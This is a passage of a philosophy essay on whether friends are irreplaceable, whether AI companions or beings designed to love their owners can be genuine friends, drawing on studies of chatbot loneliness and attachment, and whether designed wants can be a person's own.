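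Hardly anyone wishes they had spent their life with different and better friends, but a sceptic might say this only shows that love distorts judgment in a fortunate way. Attachment is a fair explanation of the eraser case, but a less convincing one for the stranger and the library, where no one is attached. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, distinguishes three ways of explaining Cohen's intuition. He raises problems for the two that appeal to the thing's existence or to people's attitudes, and prefers an "object-affecting" explanation, which focuses on what replacement does to the thing itself. For friends this seems the right place to look, since what is wrong with replacing a friend is surely something about her and not a general rule against change.

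Cohen's conservatism conflicts with the production plan, under which any arrangement should be replaced by one that yields more value. But his conservatism protects only what already exists, so it does not rule out filling empty galaxies with new people, since they would replace nobody.

Much of the evidence for irreplaceable value comes from swap tests like the one at the start of this section, and these tests can mislead. Grau mentions Jimi Hendrix's guitars. A collector may refuse a perfect new copy of one of them but happily exchange it for another that Hendrix played. Her refusal shows that history matters to her, but not that she is attached to one particular guitar. A person may also reasonably accept a swap even when something irreplaceable has gone. If a fire destroys someone's silkscreen by Andy Warhol, they may reasonably accept a nearly identical print. Bradford points out that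 the owner's collection is then as good as before, but the world has one fewer Warhol and cannot get another.

### Two Ruths

A new duplicate of Missy or of a guitar lacks the original's past. The case is harder when it is unclear who has that past. Suppose that Tom's oldest friend, Ruth, steps into a machine that records her body, takes it apart and builds two people exactly like her. Both remember the night Tom drove her to hospital, and both expect him for dinner on Friday. Neither has a better claim than the other to be Ruth, and they can't both be her, because she was one person.

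On the view that we love people for their qualities, Tom now has two of what he loved, and if one died the next morning, he would be no worse off than before the copying. That sounds wrong, and Velleman can explain why. Each Ruth is a person, each walks and talks in the way that first disarmed Tom, and neither is a backup for the other. But their worth as people doesn't settle which of them inherits Ruth's friendship with Tom.

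For Kolodny, that depends on what it takes for a relationship to continue. If it requires the same person throughout, the friendship ended in the machine, and the two women having dinner with Tom are strangers to him, even though they know his secrets. This seems too harsh, since both women care about him because of what he did for Ruth. It is more plausible that memory and concern can sustain a relationship, in which case one friendship has divided into two with a common past. Kolodny can then say that Tom has reason to love both women.

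If both Ruths inherit the past, however, it no longer distinguishes them. Grau relies on two friends' shared history being theirs alone, but here both Ruths have the same history with Tom. They are like two of Hendrix's guitars, and on the first morning their history would give Tom no reason to refuse to exchange one for the other. He would soon have such a reason. After a month he might have quarrelled with one Ruth and gone walking in the hills with the other, and swapping them would then make a difference.

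Bradford thinks the reason to protect an irreplaceable object grows stronger as fewer of its kind remain. She illustrates this with a curve on which the strength of the reason is 100 divided by the number remaining. The reason to protect each violin would have a strength of about 0.15 if 650 remained, 50 if two remained, and 100 if only one did. If the same rule applied to people, copying Ruth would halve Tom's reason to pull either woman out of a fire. Hardly anyone would accept that, so the case supports Bradford's own view that the value of persons must work differently.

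Frankfurt would probably tell Tom that there is no right answer. Tom may come to care about both women, one or neither, and his reasons will follow from that care. Frankfurt may be predicting Tom's confusion accurately. But if Tom warmed to one Ruth and dropped the other, the one he dropped would feel wronged, and Frankfurt could not easily agree with her. Kreft would point Tom to the two conversations he could now have. Both would begin where the last conversation with Ruth stopped, but they would soon differ because each woman thinks for herself.

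The verdicts change if Ruth never enters the machine, which instead copies her while she sleeps. The theories that appeal to history favour the sleeper, since she was in the car on the way to hospital and the copy only seems to remember it. Kate Abramson and Adam Leite compare love with gratitude, which people owe to whoever actually helped them, so on their view too Tom is indebted to the original Ruth. The copy is still in a miserable position because she sincerely misses a friend she has never met. Tom has reason to be kind to her, and in time they might become friends, but she would have a new place in his life rather than Ruth's.

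If someone secretly swapped the two women, Tom would notice nothing and every dinner would be as enjoyable as before. But he would be mistaken about whom he was talking to, much as users of Nozick's experience machine are mistaken about where they are. People who think that only experiences matter should see no loss. Everyone else can say that Tom has lost his friend without knowing it.

### A planner with regrets

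Chappell argues in *Value Receptacles* that utilitarians, who judge actions by how much wellbeing they produce, can avoid the mistake of treating people as interchangeable. Someone who wants to produce as much value as possible may seem bound to treat Tom's friends that way. The ethicist Peter Singer describes this worry by comparing sentient beings to receptacles: it doesn't matter if one breaks, as long as its contents go into another without spilling.

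Chappell imagines Connie, who has only enough antidote to save one of two people who have swallowed poison. Total wellbeing will be the same whichever she saves, so she feels completely indifferent, as if choosing between a $20 bill and two tens. Chappell agrees that Connie is making a serious moral mistake. He argues that her mistake is to have only one basic aim, maximizing total wellbeing, and to treat each person as a mere means to it.

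A utilitarian can instead value each person's wellbeing separately, as an end in itself. Chappell calls this token-pluralistic utilitarianism, because there are as many basic goods as there are people, even if those goods are all of one type. Faced with Connie's choice, such a utilitarian would be torn rather than indifferent. He would still make trade-offs, but with regret. Someone who invests $5 and gets back $10 has nothing to regret, because both sums serve the single end of having money. But if he harms one person to help another more, he has reason to regret the harm for the first person's sake, even if the act was right.

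This is a good answer to the charge that maximisers cannot see people as individuals. It is less reassuring to a friend who fears being replaced, because the new utilitarian acts as the old one would if both give the same weight to everyone's wellbeing. Suppose he could exchange Ruth for somebody slightly happier. Chappell adds that death is bad partly because it cuts short a person's plans, so killing Ruth to make room for the newcomer could easily lower the total. But in Grau's original case nobody dies and nobody's plans fail. The utilitarian could count Tom's grief against the swap, but if the gains were larger he would go ahead with regret. Cohen's conservative would at least sometimes refuse. Most people would want a friend to refuse too, and the friend's regret would not comfort them much.

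Chappell finds it harder to extend his view to people who do not exist yet. A utilitarian can care about an existing stranger for that stranger's own sake, at least in the sense that he would if he knew about them. He cannot care in this way about someone who may never exist, because there is no particular person to care about. Chappell suggests that the utilitarian can still wish separately, for example, that Bill has a happy child and that Max has one, and can regret it if only one wish comes true. Chappell is less sure about more remote cases, such as whether the hundredth child born in 2500 will be a boy or a girl, where indifference may seem the only sensible response.

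Almost none of the people in an optimized future would exist yet when a planner chose whom to create. The planner could treat the candidates as interchangeable at that stage without slighting anyone, although whether a second copy of a person adds as much to the world as the first would remain an open question. Once the people existed and had made friends, replacing one with another would deprive particular people of each other, even if the planner had made them all from the same design.

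## Can friends be made to order?

A planner who couldn't replace Tom's old friend could still offer him a new one, designed to suit him. Companies already sell something like this. One example is Replika, a chatbot that its maker advertises as an empathetic friend. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) notes that the chatbot was reported in 2024 to have more than 30 million registered users.

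A designed companion might feel nothing, as most people assume about today's chatbots, or it might be a conscious being that really loves its owner. Friendship requires something from both sides, so the two cases raise different problems.

### What friendship requires

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that unrequited friendship, unlike unrequited love, makes no sense. Nearly every philosophical account of friendship requires each friend to care about the other for the other's sake. Pismenny and Brogaard illustrate this in *Vices of Friendship* with a case from the philosopher Michael Stocker. A friend visits you in hospital, and when you ask why she came, she says that she always tries to do her moral duty. She has been kind, but you would probably be disappointed that she didn't come out of concern for you.

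Friends also do things together. In *With Friends Like These*, Lott and Hasselberger (2025) imagine two people who care about each other and know it, but never talk, go to the cinema or celebrate a birthday together. Their relationship might be fine, but it isn't a friendship.

Many accounts also require some degree of equality. Pismenny and Brogaard describe an Aristotelian view on which friends may differ in character and ambition, but neither should have much more power than the other, because the weaker friend might then follow the stronger out of intimidation. Prescott and Robillard (2020), in *Are friends electric?*, object that people have deep and loyal relationships with dogs and with relatives who depend on them. These examples show that unequal relationships can be valuable, but not whether they are friendships in the full sense.

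Finally, each friend must be free to end the friendship, or staying in it would reveal nothing about how they feel. Lott and Hasselberger hold that friends know about each other's care and voluntarily welcome it. Friends don't need to be able to get away from each other, since two prisoners who share a cell can become friends.

### A companion that feels nothing

John Danaher, one of the two philosophers who described the achievement gap, argues in *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship* (2019) that robots can be friends even in the most demanding sense. He developed the idea in an earlier post for IEET, an institute that studies the ethics of new technology. There he uses Aristotle's distinction between friends who are useful, friends who are fun, and friends who share values and make each other better people. He lists four conditions for the last kind: shared values and interests,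 honesty, equality, and a variety of shared activities.

Critics say a robot without an inner life has no values to share and can only pretend to care. Danaher replies that nobody can see into a human friend's mind either, so people judge a friend's sincerity by what the friend says and does over time. If consistent behaviour is good enough evidence for human friends, he argues, it should be good enough for robots. Robots currently fail because their performance isn't convincing enough, which engineers may be able to fix.

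Prvulovich (2025) answers, in the prize-winning essay *Can AI friends escape the charge of parasociality or inauthenticity?*, that people have more to go on than behaviour. Each person knows that they have feelings and can reasonably suppose that other humans do too. An actor may weep as convincingly as a grieving widow, but the audience knows he is acting. Prvulovich thinks that knowing how language models work should have the same effect.

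Prvulovich is right that background knowledge can undermine the evidence of behaviour, but he may overestimate what that knowledge shows. A description of brain cells passing signals would not reveal that a brain has feelings either. The more basic problem is that Danaher infers what friendship is from how people recognise it. A forged banknote that fools every shopkeeper is still forged, even though shopkeepers judge banknotes by their appearance.

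Danaher also doubts that a robot is deceptive if everything it does is consistent with caring. Even if a companion that feels nothing can't lie, its manufacturer can still mislead customers. In a thesis on human-robot relationships, Hornsby distinguishes users who believe that a robot is their friend, whom she considers delusional, from users who knowingly play make-believe. The second group aren't deceived, but they have only an imaginary friend.

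Other philosophers set lower requirements for friendship. In *Human-AI friendship*, Weijers and Munn deny that a friend has to feel love or anything like it. Prvulovich takes them to mean that good intentions are enough, and objects that a nurse can have good intentions towards a patient without being a friend. The nurse example shows that good intentions are not enough, but it doesn't show that feelings are necessary. In *It’s Friendship, Jim, but Not as We Know It*, Helen Ryland treats friendship as a matter of degree and argues that people can already have some degree of it with robots.

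Lott and Hasselberger think this debate overlooks half of the problem. They agree that a chatbot cannot care about its user, but argue that the user also cannot be a friend to the chatbot. Being a friend means caring about someone's good for their own sake, which is possible only if they have a good of their own. In their example, cyanide is bad for a camel whatever anyone wants from it, but sand in the fuel line is bad for a car only because people want cars to run. They think a chatbot, like a car, has no good of its own.

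A defender of chatbots might say that users love the character they talk to, not the software. Lott and Hasselberger respond by imagining Lamentbot, a program that trains therapists by portraying someone in despair. If a virus made the character cheerful, the program would be broken, and nobody's life would have improved. This argument is convincing if nothing in the machine feels anything, because users could then enjoy the character and miss it when it changes, but could not make its life better.

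Danaher's more modest fallback claim is that robots can at least be useful or fun. They might even improve human friendships. For example, a disabled man who has a robot to lift and wash him no longer needs his friends to do it, and can meet them on more equal terms. Critics fear that robots will instead crowd out human friends. Researchers can test both predictions, at least for today's chatbots.

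### Loneliness

Chatbots seem to reduce loneliness in the short term. In a week-long experiment, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) found that people felt less lonely just after talking to a chatbot than just before. Loneliness also declined over the week in a control group without a chatbot, possibly because the researchers' daily questions felt like attention.

Longer trials are less encouraging. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined three ways of communicating (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). On average, participants became very slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less. Every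 group used a chatbot, so the season or another outside influence could explain both changes.

The heaviest users in that trial ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on the chatbot and less social, even after Fang and colleagues adjusted for participants' starting scores. But participants chose how long to chat beyond the minimum, and their average use ranged from about one to 28 minutes a day. Heavy use may have made people lonelier, or people who were becoming lonelier may have chatted more.

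Trials that compare chatbots with another activity provide clearer evidence. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), Guingrich and Graziano tested whether using a companion chatbot for three weeks helped or harmed people's social lives. According to a summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), 183 people either talked to the chatbot or played word games every day. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming.

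UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a Canadian trial in which Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues randomly divided 296 first-semester university students into three groups. For two weeks, students in the first group each texted a student they didn't know, those in the second chatted with a supportive AI "friend" called Sam, and those in the third wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only the first group became less lonely, by around 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

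Sam's messages expressed more empathy than the human partners' messages, and students were in a less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after writing in the journal. But students were more likely to respond with care when texting a person. Li suggests that people feel they matter when they can give support as well as receive it. Lott and Hasselberger similarly argue that a chatbot gives its user nobody to care for. The trial did not test Li's explanation directly, though. Its senior author, Elizabeth Dunn, also cautions that chatbots may be more valuable to isolated people than to students surrounded by potential friends.

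Some evidence also suggests that chatbots displace human company. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that sustained AI companionship predicted less interaction with other people, which in turn predicted lower wellbeing. This does not establish the cause, since people who were already unhappy or isolated may have been more likely to keep using an AI companion.

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or two weeks. The two-week group became slightly less lonely, by a tenth of a standard deviation, and met more people in person. Their mood and general wellbeing did not measurably improve. Since 84% of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, the trial provides little evidence about AI companionship. It suggests that people lose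 some contact with others when they no longer need to ask them for help.

### Attachment

People can become attached to a chatbot even if it doesn't make them less lonely. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a language model's internal workings to produce five versions, from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation.

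The warmer versions did not detectably improve users' emotional or social health compared with the colder ones, but users were sadder when conversations with them ended, by about 6 points on a 100-point scale. Users rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less.

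At the end, participants could take extra time to say goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. People who had talked to it only once were considerably less likely to say goodbye, but Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign people to the longer or shorter study. On average, users still considered the AI more of a tool than a friend.

Stronger attachments show when companies change their products. In early 2023, Replika's maker removed erotic roleplay from the app. One user quoted by Lott and Hasselberger wrote that "it's like losing a best friend". *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), by De Freitas and colleagues, treats the change as a natural experiment. According to Do and colleagues' summary of the results, users could feel that their companion had become someone else, mourn it and suffer worse mental health, even though they could still talk to it. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term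 Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) suggests that users experience this loss when an update changes several features they had relied on to recognise their companion.

Something similar happened in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 and withdrew its earlier model GPT-4o. Users protested under the slogan #Keep4o. Some had practical complaints, but others described GPT-4o as a friend. An analysis cited by Do and colleagues found that users regarded the model as irreplaceable.

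Do and colleagues also studied 30 disruptions of this kind on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. Reddit posts expressed more anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts immediately afterwards. It is hard to generalise from the size of these reactions. Except where users had lost their companion entirely, the researchers included a disruption only if there was already evidence that users had reacted badly. People who post about a companion may also be unusually attached to it.

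The protesters seem to have wanted something different from what Tom wants. They asked OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o, which would have meant running the same model again. When the companion service Soulmate shut down, many users tried to recreate their companions on other platforms. Tom would not accept a recreated Ruth, because a duplicate would lack her past. Perhaps these users were attached to a character that can appear in more than one place, like the hero of a series of novels. But some may have believed that the same individual would return.

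These findings don't settle whether a chatbot can be a friend. Relief from loneliness is a poor test of friendship, because the students in Li's trial felt less lonely after texting strangers, who were not yet friends in any demanding sense, and real friends sometimes fail to relieve loneliness. Attachment is no better a test. Danaher describes American soldiers in Iraq who held a funeral with a 21-gun salute for Boomer, a bomb-disposal robot that nobody had designed to be lovable. A trial can measure whether people feel cared for, but finding out whether a chatbot cares about them would mean studying the machine, and it is a philosophical question whether friendship requires such care.

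### A being designed to love its owner

Suppose a company makes Iris, a conscious being with moods and feelings, and designs her to love Martin, who ordered her. She cares about him for his own sake, and he can care about her too, because her life can go well or badly for her.

Lott and Hasselberger could accept this. They observe that people breed dogs to be gentle companions and use IVF to have children they hope to love, and that these dogs and children are living beings, not mere tools. Iris is a harder case for their comparison between cars and camels, because her makers gave her a purpose, as a car's makers do. But pain would be bad for Iris whatever her purpose, so her feelings, rather than a natural origin, seem to give her a good of her own.

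Iris's love also isn't fake just because somebody caused it. Evolution disposed parents to love their children, and the children are no worse off for that. Iris could at least sincerely want Martin to be happy, though whether desires chosen by a designer can be her own is a separate question.

If that is all she wants, Martin can do nothing for her sake except look after himself. Pismenny and Brogaard describe an "altruists' dilemma", in which two friends who each want only to benefit the other get stuck as easily as two selfish people. If Martin asked Iris where she would like to eat, she could only answer "wherever you like". Her designers could solve this by giving her tastes and projects of her own, but then she would sometimes want to spend the evening without him.

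A good friend may also need to oppose him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that friends normally trust each other to step in when one of them is harming himself. If Martin were drinking too much, a companion who loved him might hide the bottle, while one designed to please him would pour another glass. Customers might prefer the companion designed to please, even though it would be a worse friend.

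Martin also owns Iris. If he can return her to the company or switch her off, he can never be sure whether she agrees with him or fears him. A planner could remove this inequality by giving her legal rights, an income and somewhere else to live.

Even then, Iris might be free to leave but never want to. This alone isn't objectionable, since the same is true of many devoted husbands and wives. But most of them would stop loving a partner who became cruel enough. If Iris would adore Martin however he treated her, her devotion would not be a response to him, and he could take no credit for keeping it. Yet the company can guarantee her love only if nothing he does could end it. The guarantee is therefore a more serious obstacle to friendship than the fact that somebody designed her.

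Prvulovich suggests that people value friendship partly because a friend has singled them out and given them a special place in the friend's world. Iris did not single Martin out, since she would have loved his neighbour if the neighbour had placed the order. But small children also love whoever brings them up, and parents don't think less of the children's love for that reason. It matters more whether Iris's love comes to depend on what she and Martin have done together. A planner could avoid the problem by creating people who are good at friendship and letting them choose their own friends.

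### One friend for a million people

It would take fewer resources to design one excellent friend and share it. A human could not be that friend to a million people, because even without sleeping they would have less than a tenth of a second a day for each. Software can hold many conversations at once, and Fang and colleagues cite an estimate that Character.AI was handling 20,000 queries a second. A large enough mind might know each of its million friends as well as Ruth knows Tom, and grieve for each of them as deeply.

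A friend shared by many people could not put each of them first. Suppose two of its friends, Anna and Ben, apply for the same flat, and both ask for help with the application. A human friend of Anna's would normally take her side. The shared friend has equal reason to help both, so its help gives neither an advantage over the other. Even if it counts a friend's interests ten times as heavily as a stranger's, it gives Anna's and Ben's interests the same weight. If everyone in the world were its friend, everyone's interests would get that same tenfold weight, and it would make the same choices as an impartial benefactor.

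Human friendships have this limit too, because someone with six close friends can't always put each of them first. The special treatment weakens as the number of friends grows. Jennifer Whiting might not regard this as a loss. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks that many people are equally worthy of anyone's concern, and that personal history and accident largely explain why people care specially about only a few. That may explain who deserves concern, but it doesn't explain why Anna would feel let down if her closest friend were as eager for Ben to get the flat as for her to get it.

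A planner could avoid the problem by making a million copies of Iris, each with one friend, so that each copy could take her own friend's side. But the copies would have to keep separate memories and make separate decisions. If they pooled their memories every night, for example, the combined mind would have a million friends and know the secrets of both sides in every quarrel.

Today's chatbots are only partly separate in this way. Two people's conversations with the same model may share no memories, so they resemble conversations with two companions. But one company controls the model and, as GPT-4o's users discovered, can change or withdraw every companion at once. A friend who was on Anna's side would need to be more independent.

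A million independent copies of Iris would also be a million more people. The planner would have to count the copies' lives as well as their friends' lives, and ask whether one friend was enough for each copy.

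## Can wants that someone else designed be a person's own?

Iris loves Martin because a company designed her to. She may be sincere, but we can still ask whether the love is hers or the company's. The same question would arise for a whole population if a planner created people to love whatever life was planned for them. They would never complain, but whether they lived authentically would depend on what makes a want a person's own.

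Philosophers often discuss whether a want is a person's own as part of autonomy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) introduces as self-government. Autonomy also involves control over what one does, among other things. A prisoner who longs to go sailing has little control over his days, but the longing is still his own.

### Two kinds of test

In 1971, Harry Frankfurt proposed that whether a want is a person's own depends only on how it fits with their other wants, including their wants about their own wants. A drug addict may crave the drug but also want to be rid of the craving. If he takes the drug anyway, the craving moves him like a force from outside. Another addict may be glad of his craving and try to revive it if it faded. On Frankfurt's view, this second addict's craving is his own because he endorses it. Philosophers call such views structural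 because they are based only on how a person's mind is arranged now.

One difficulty is that people may simply find the endorsing want in themselves too. If it needs approval from a higher want, that one needs approval from another, without end. Frankfurt eventually answered that the series can stop when a person is wholehearted, meaning she is satisfied with the want and feels no pull to change it.

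Historical views, as Mogensen explains in *Once More Without Feeling*, hold that autonomy depends on a person's past as well as her present state of mind, and that certain kinds of past manipulation would rule it out. In John Christman's version, the test is whether she would have resisted the process that gave her the want if she had attended to it with a clear head. Suppose a woman became a doctor because her parents talked about medicine at every dinner. If she can look back on those dinners without objecting, her ambition passes the test. If she learns that her parents also hid her acceptance letter from a music college, it may fail, although she wants to be a doctor as much as ever.

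According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Alfred Mele's account of autonomy requires that a person be able to reflect critically on her desires and change them as a result. Her values also must not come from a process that bypassed her control over her own mental life.

### The student and the dean

Mele supports the historical condition with a story, which Bales retells in *Against Willing Servitude* (2024). Ann is an industrious graduate student, and Beth is less industrious but thriving in her own way. The dean cannot tolerate this, so he hypnotises Beth and turns her into Ann's psychological twin in every relevant respect. In the version in 1000-Word Philosophy's *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility* (2019), Beth now wants to study and wants to have that want.

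Frankfurt's test cannot distinguish between the two women, yet most people think that Ann's devotion to her work is her own and Beth's is not. Frankfurt accepted this kind of result, holding that someone who receives a whole new character from a manipulator is responsible for what that character leads her to do, because circumstances beyond our control shape us all. The historical explanation seems better. Ann acquired her values while she was able to question them, whereas the dean bypassed Beth's ability to do so.

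But the dean also committed a separate wrong by destroying the values Beth already had. If she had asked for the hypnosis because she was tired of missing deadlines, the same technique would have produced the same mind, and far fewer people would call the result inauthentic. A planner who creates new people has no earlier values to destroy. Petersen, in *Designing People to Serve*, suggests that people distrust designed wants partly because they confuse design with brainwashing somebody who wanted something else. Testing whether design is objectionable in itself requires a case in which the person's wants were designed from the beginning.

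### A life planned from conception

Mele's second story provides one. John Martin Fischer discusses it in *Zygote Argument Remixed*. The goddess Diana lives in a deterministic universe, where the past and the laws of nature allow only one future. She wants a particular event to occur in thirty years, so she arranges the atoms of a fertilised egg, or zygote, in a woman called Mary. The zygote grows into Ernie, who has an ordinary upbringing. Thirty years later he thinks carefully, decides that a certain act is best, and performs it, which brings about Diana's event. Mele builds an argument on this:

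1. Ernie does not act freely and is not morally responsible, because of how Diana produced his zygote.
2. As far as freedom and responsibility go, there is no significant difference between how Ernie's zygote came to exist and how any other human zygote comes to exist in a deterministic universe.
3. Therefore nobody in a deterministic universe acts freely or is morally responsible.

A structural theorist will reject the first premise, since Ernie endorses his wants as fully as anyone does. Fischer also rejects it, but for a different reason. He imagines that Ernie's parents, John and Mary, had equally specific intentions when they conceived him, and argues that those intentions do not affect whether an adult is responsible for something he does thirty years later.

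Historical theorists have trouble siding with Diana's critics. The dean bypassed Beth's ability to judge her own values, but Ernie did not exist when Diana acted, so he had no such ability to bypass. He then had a childhood, met other people and could change his mind in the usual ways. Theorists who object only to bypassing must therefore accept that his values are his own. Historical theorists who disagree can reject the second premise and hold that Diana's intention sets Ernie apart from people whom nobody planned. But if lightning had arranged the same atoms in the same way, Ernie would have lived the same life and thought the same thoughts, and it is hard to believe that his love of, say, gardening would have been any more his own.

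In *Aborting the zygote argument* (2012), Stephen Kearns examines four ways of understanding the argument and concludes that none threatens the view that freedom is compatible with determinism. Part of the difficulty is that if determinism makes Ernie unfree, the argument is circular, because its first premise already contains its conclusion. If Diana makes him unfree, the second premise is false, because ordinary zygotes have no Diana. Mickelson offers a third explanation, that Ernie is unfree because he did not create himself. Nobody in any universe creates themselves. If people had to do so for their wants to be their own, nobody's wants would be, and authenticity could not make one future better than another.

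Responsibility also demands more than ownership does. A six-year-old's passion for drawing can be entirely her own, even though no one would yet hold her fully responsible for what she does. Someone who thinks Ernie is not to blame for his act could likewise accept that his wants are his own.

### "Finally myself"

People already alter their own wants and moods, and some feel more authentic afterwards. In *Listening to Prozac* (1993), the psychiatrist Peter Kramer described a patient he called Tess, who became more confident and sociable on the antidepressant than she had ever been. Some months after she stopped taking it, she told him that she was not herself, although the self she missed had existed only while she was on the drug.

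The bioethicist Carl Elliott found such changes troubling, because a drug might give someone a better personality that is not theirs. He imagined an accountant in suburban Illinois who feels that his comfortable life is empty. An antidepressant might cure the feeling, but the feeling may be an accurate response to his life. David DeGrazia, another bioethicist, replied in 2000 that Elliott treats the self as something people find, when they also partly create it. He described Marina, a woman who is not ill but has thought hard about who she wants to be, and asks for Prozac to become more outgoing. DeGrazia sees her choice as a way of shaping her own life.

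DeGrazia seems right about Marina, who wanted the change before she took the drug. If she is still glad of it afterwards, she has approved of it in two different states of mind. Beth approved of her new values only after hypnosis had produced her approval. Elliott's worry applies better to cases where unhappiness is evidence about people's circumstances. People whose moods a planner had adjusted to make them content with a dull world would pass Frankfurt's test, but they would have lost their best evidence that the world was dull.

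### Grown or made

Parents cannot get an embryo's consent before editing it. In *The Future of Human Nature* (2003), Habermas argues that editing children to have traits their parents prefer could stop them from seeing themselves as authors of their own lives. In *Autonomy, Natality and Freedom* (2015), Jonathan Pugh separates two arguments for this claim that critics often treat as one.

One argument concerns parents' expectations. Suppose parents give their daughter genes that favour musical talent, hoping that she will live a certain way. If they had sent her to piano lessons instead, she could have argued, sulked or given up, but she cannot respond to her genes in these ways. Bostrom has replied that enhancements can open more life plans than they close, so she may have more freedom than other children. But as Pugh explains, having more options does not help if she feels unable to take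 the one she wants, and being told that she may rebel might not change this, because what she wants to rebel against is part of her.

Habermas's other argument relies on natality, the philosopher Hannah Arendt's term for the fact that every birth is a new beginning. Upbringing shapes people deeply, so Habermas thinks they can see their actions as their own only if some part of them came before it. An origin in nature, or in God, provides this because no other person controls it. If the parents designed the child's nature too, every part of her seems to result from someone else's decision.

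Habermas says that genetic design would affect a person through her knowledge that someone designed her, however little the genes determined. Wienmeister (2022), in *Rereading Habermas in Times of CRISPR-cas*, thinks that some critics therefore misread Habermas when they accuse him of exaggerating the power of genes. But Habermas makes a serious concession when he admits that people might get used to the knowledge and ask, "so what?" And if the knowledge does the damage, parents could prevent it by keeping the edit secret, though hardly anyone would think that was better.

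Pugh also sees a tension in Habermas's view that edits to prevent terrible diseases are permissible because parents can presume the child would consent. Such an edit still replaces chance with a decision, so the natality argument should count against it. Habermas might reply that curing a disease imposes no particular values on the child, but health is itself a value, and some deaf parents do not regard deafness as something to cure.

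The simplest reply to Habermas is that nobody chooses her own starting point. *Will we be the authors of our lives?*, a review in Times Higher Education, points out that every human genome is already the contingent record of past reproductive success. Petersen adds that it would be strange if our moral standing depended on whether evolution or God had designed us. The reply succeeds against the idea that a person must have chosen her starting point to be the author of her life. It does not fully answer Habermas, who was willing to accept God as an origin but objected to an origin in the will of another human being, who should be the child's equal. His objection is therefore less to design than to the relationship between a person and her designer.

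### People who love laundry

That relationship matters most when the designer wants something in return. Petersen imagines a Person-o-Matic, a machine that can build a person to almost any specification out of metal or living cells. Some buttons produce people who love sculpture or mathematics, and others produce people who get as much pleasure from clean, folded laundry as humans get from a fine meal. Petersen argues that it may be permissible to press all of these buttons, although the launderers would have the same moral standing as anyone else.

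Petersen's main argument compares two people with identical minds. Over millions of years, natural selection might produce humans who like nothing better than helping others. Nobody would think them less autonomous than people are now, or think it wrong to give birth to one. The Person-o-Matic could make a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of such a person. If the duplicate were less autonomous, it could only be because of how she came into existence. Petersen finds this implausible, and applies the same reasoning to people designed to want to do laundry.

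He also denies that the makers would be using the launderer as a mere means, since she would be pursuing her own ends while serving theirs. If she reasoned her way out of her love of laundry, it would be wrong to make her continue. If nudity came into fashion and the laundry ran out, her makers would owe her clothes dirtied just for her to wash, which would be a rather sad kind of artificial purpose. She also could not complain that they should have made her a sculptor, because the sculptor would have been somebody else.

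Bales answers this last point with the philosopher Gregory Kavka's case of a couple who have a child only in order to sell it into slavery. The child may prefer this life to never having existed, but the couple still act wrongly. Petersen concedes that an act can be wrong without making anyone worse off, and admits he cannot always shake the feeling that his own conclusion is "ethically fishy".

Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020), in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, try to explain the feeling. They begin with a talking cow from Douglas Adams's novels that recommends its own rump to diners and is offended when one of them orders a salad. In their version, the cow has a mind that entitles it to be treated as the diners' equal, but it values its life less than their dinner. They also describe Robo-Jeeves, a butler with human-like capacities who wants whatever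 his owner wants. If his owner irrationally prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, Robo-Jeeves must have the same preferences. Schwitzgebel and Garza propose that anyone who creates beings with human moral status should give them a proper sense of their own worth.

Menial work is compatible with self-respect. *Against Designing "Safe" and "Aligned" AI Persons (Even If They're Happy)* (Schwitzgebel, 2025) describes Cam, who has cleaned up after students in a university cafeteria since the 1980s. He enjoys the job, reads in the evenings and rides his motorcycle through the desert at weekends. Schwitzgebel thinks that a robot could choose a similar life for similar reasons without lacking self-respect. Such a robot would quit if conditions became bad, and it would not give up its motorcycle just because a human wanted it.

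Self-respect explains why it would be wrong to create the cow, but it less clearly shows whether the cow's wants are its own. People can be mistaken about their own worth, and the mistaken view can still be theirs. Bales, who thinks self-respect is part of autonomy, cites the philosopher Thomas Hill's example of a wife who devotes herself entirely to serving her husband. One can agree that she undervalues herself and still think the devotion is her own.

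Schwitzgebel and Garza's hardest case, which doesn't involve servility, is Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft that comes into existence in orbit and immediately begins a three-day scientific plunge into the Sun. It knows its makers gave it this goal, affirms the goal and dies in ecstasy. Second Probe has robot parents, goes to school, outgrows its childish values and chooses to become a solar scientist. It eventually makes the same plunge for the same reasons, with a mind that may differ from Sun Probe's only in its memories. Frankfurt's test gives the same result for both. Schwitzgebel and Garza think Second Probe owns its choice more fully, because it had years to encounter other values and reject its own. They conclude that if a being can reflect on its values, its makers owe it a similar opportunity.

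Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, draw a harsher conclusion from Mele's theory. They argue that a robot's engineered history would undermine its autonomy even if it had every capacity that moral agency requires. This seems too strong. Second Probe's first, childish values presumably came from engineers too, but what it did with them afterwards should also matter to whether it is autonomous.

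### Design, purpose and closed alternatives

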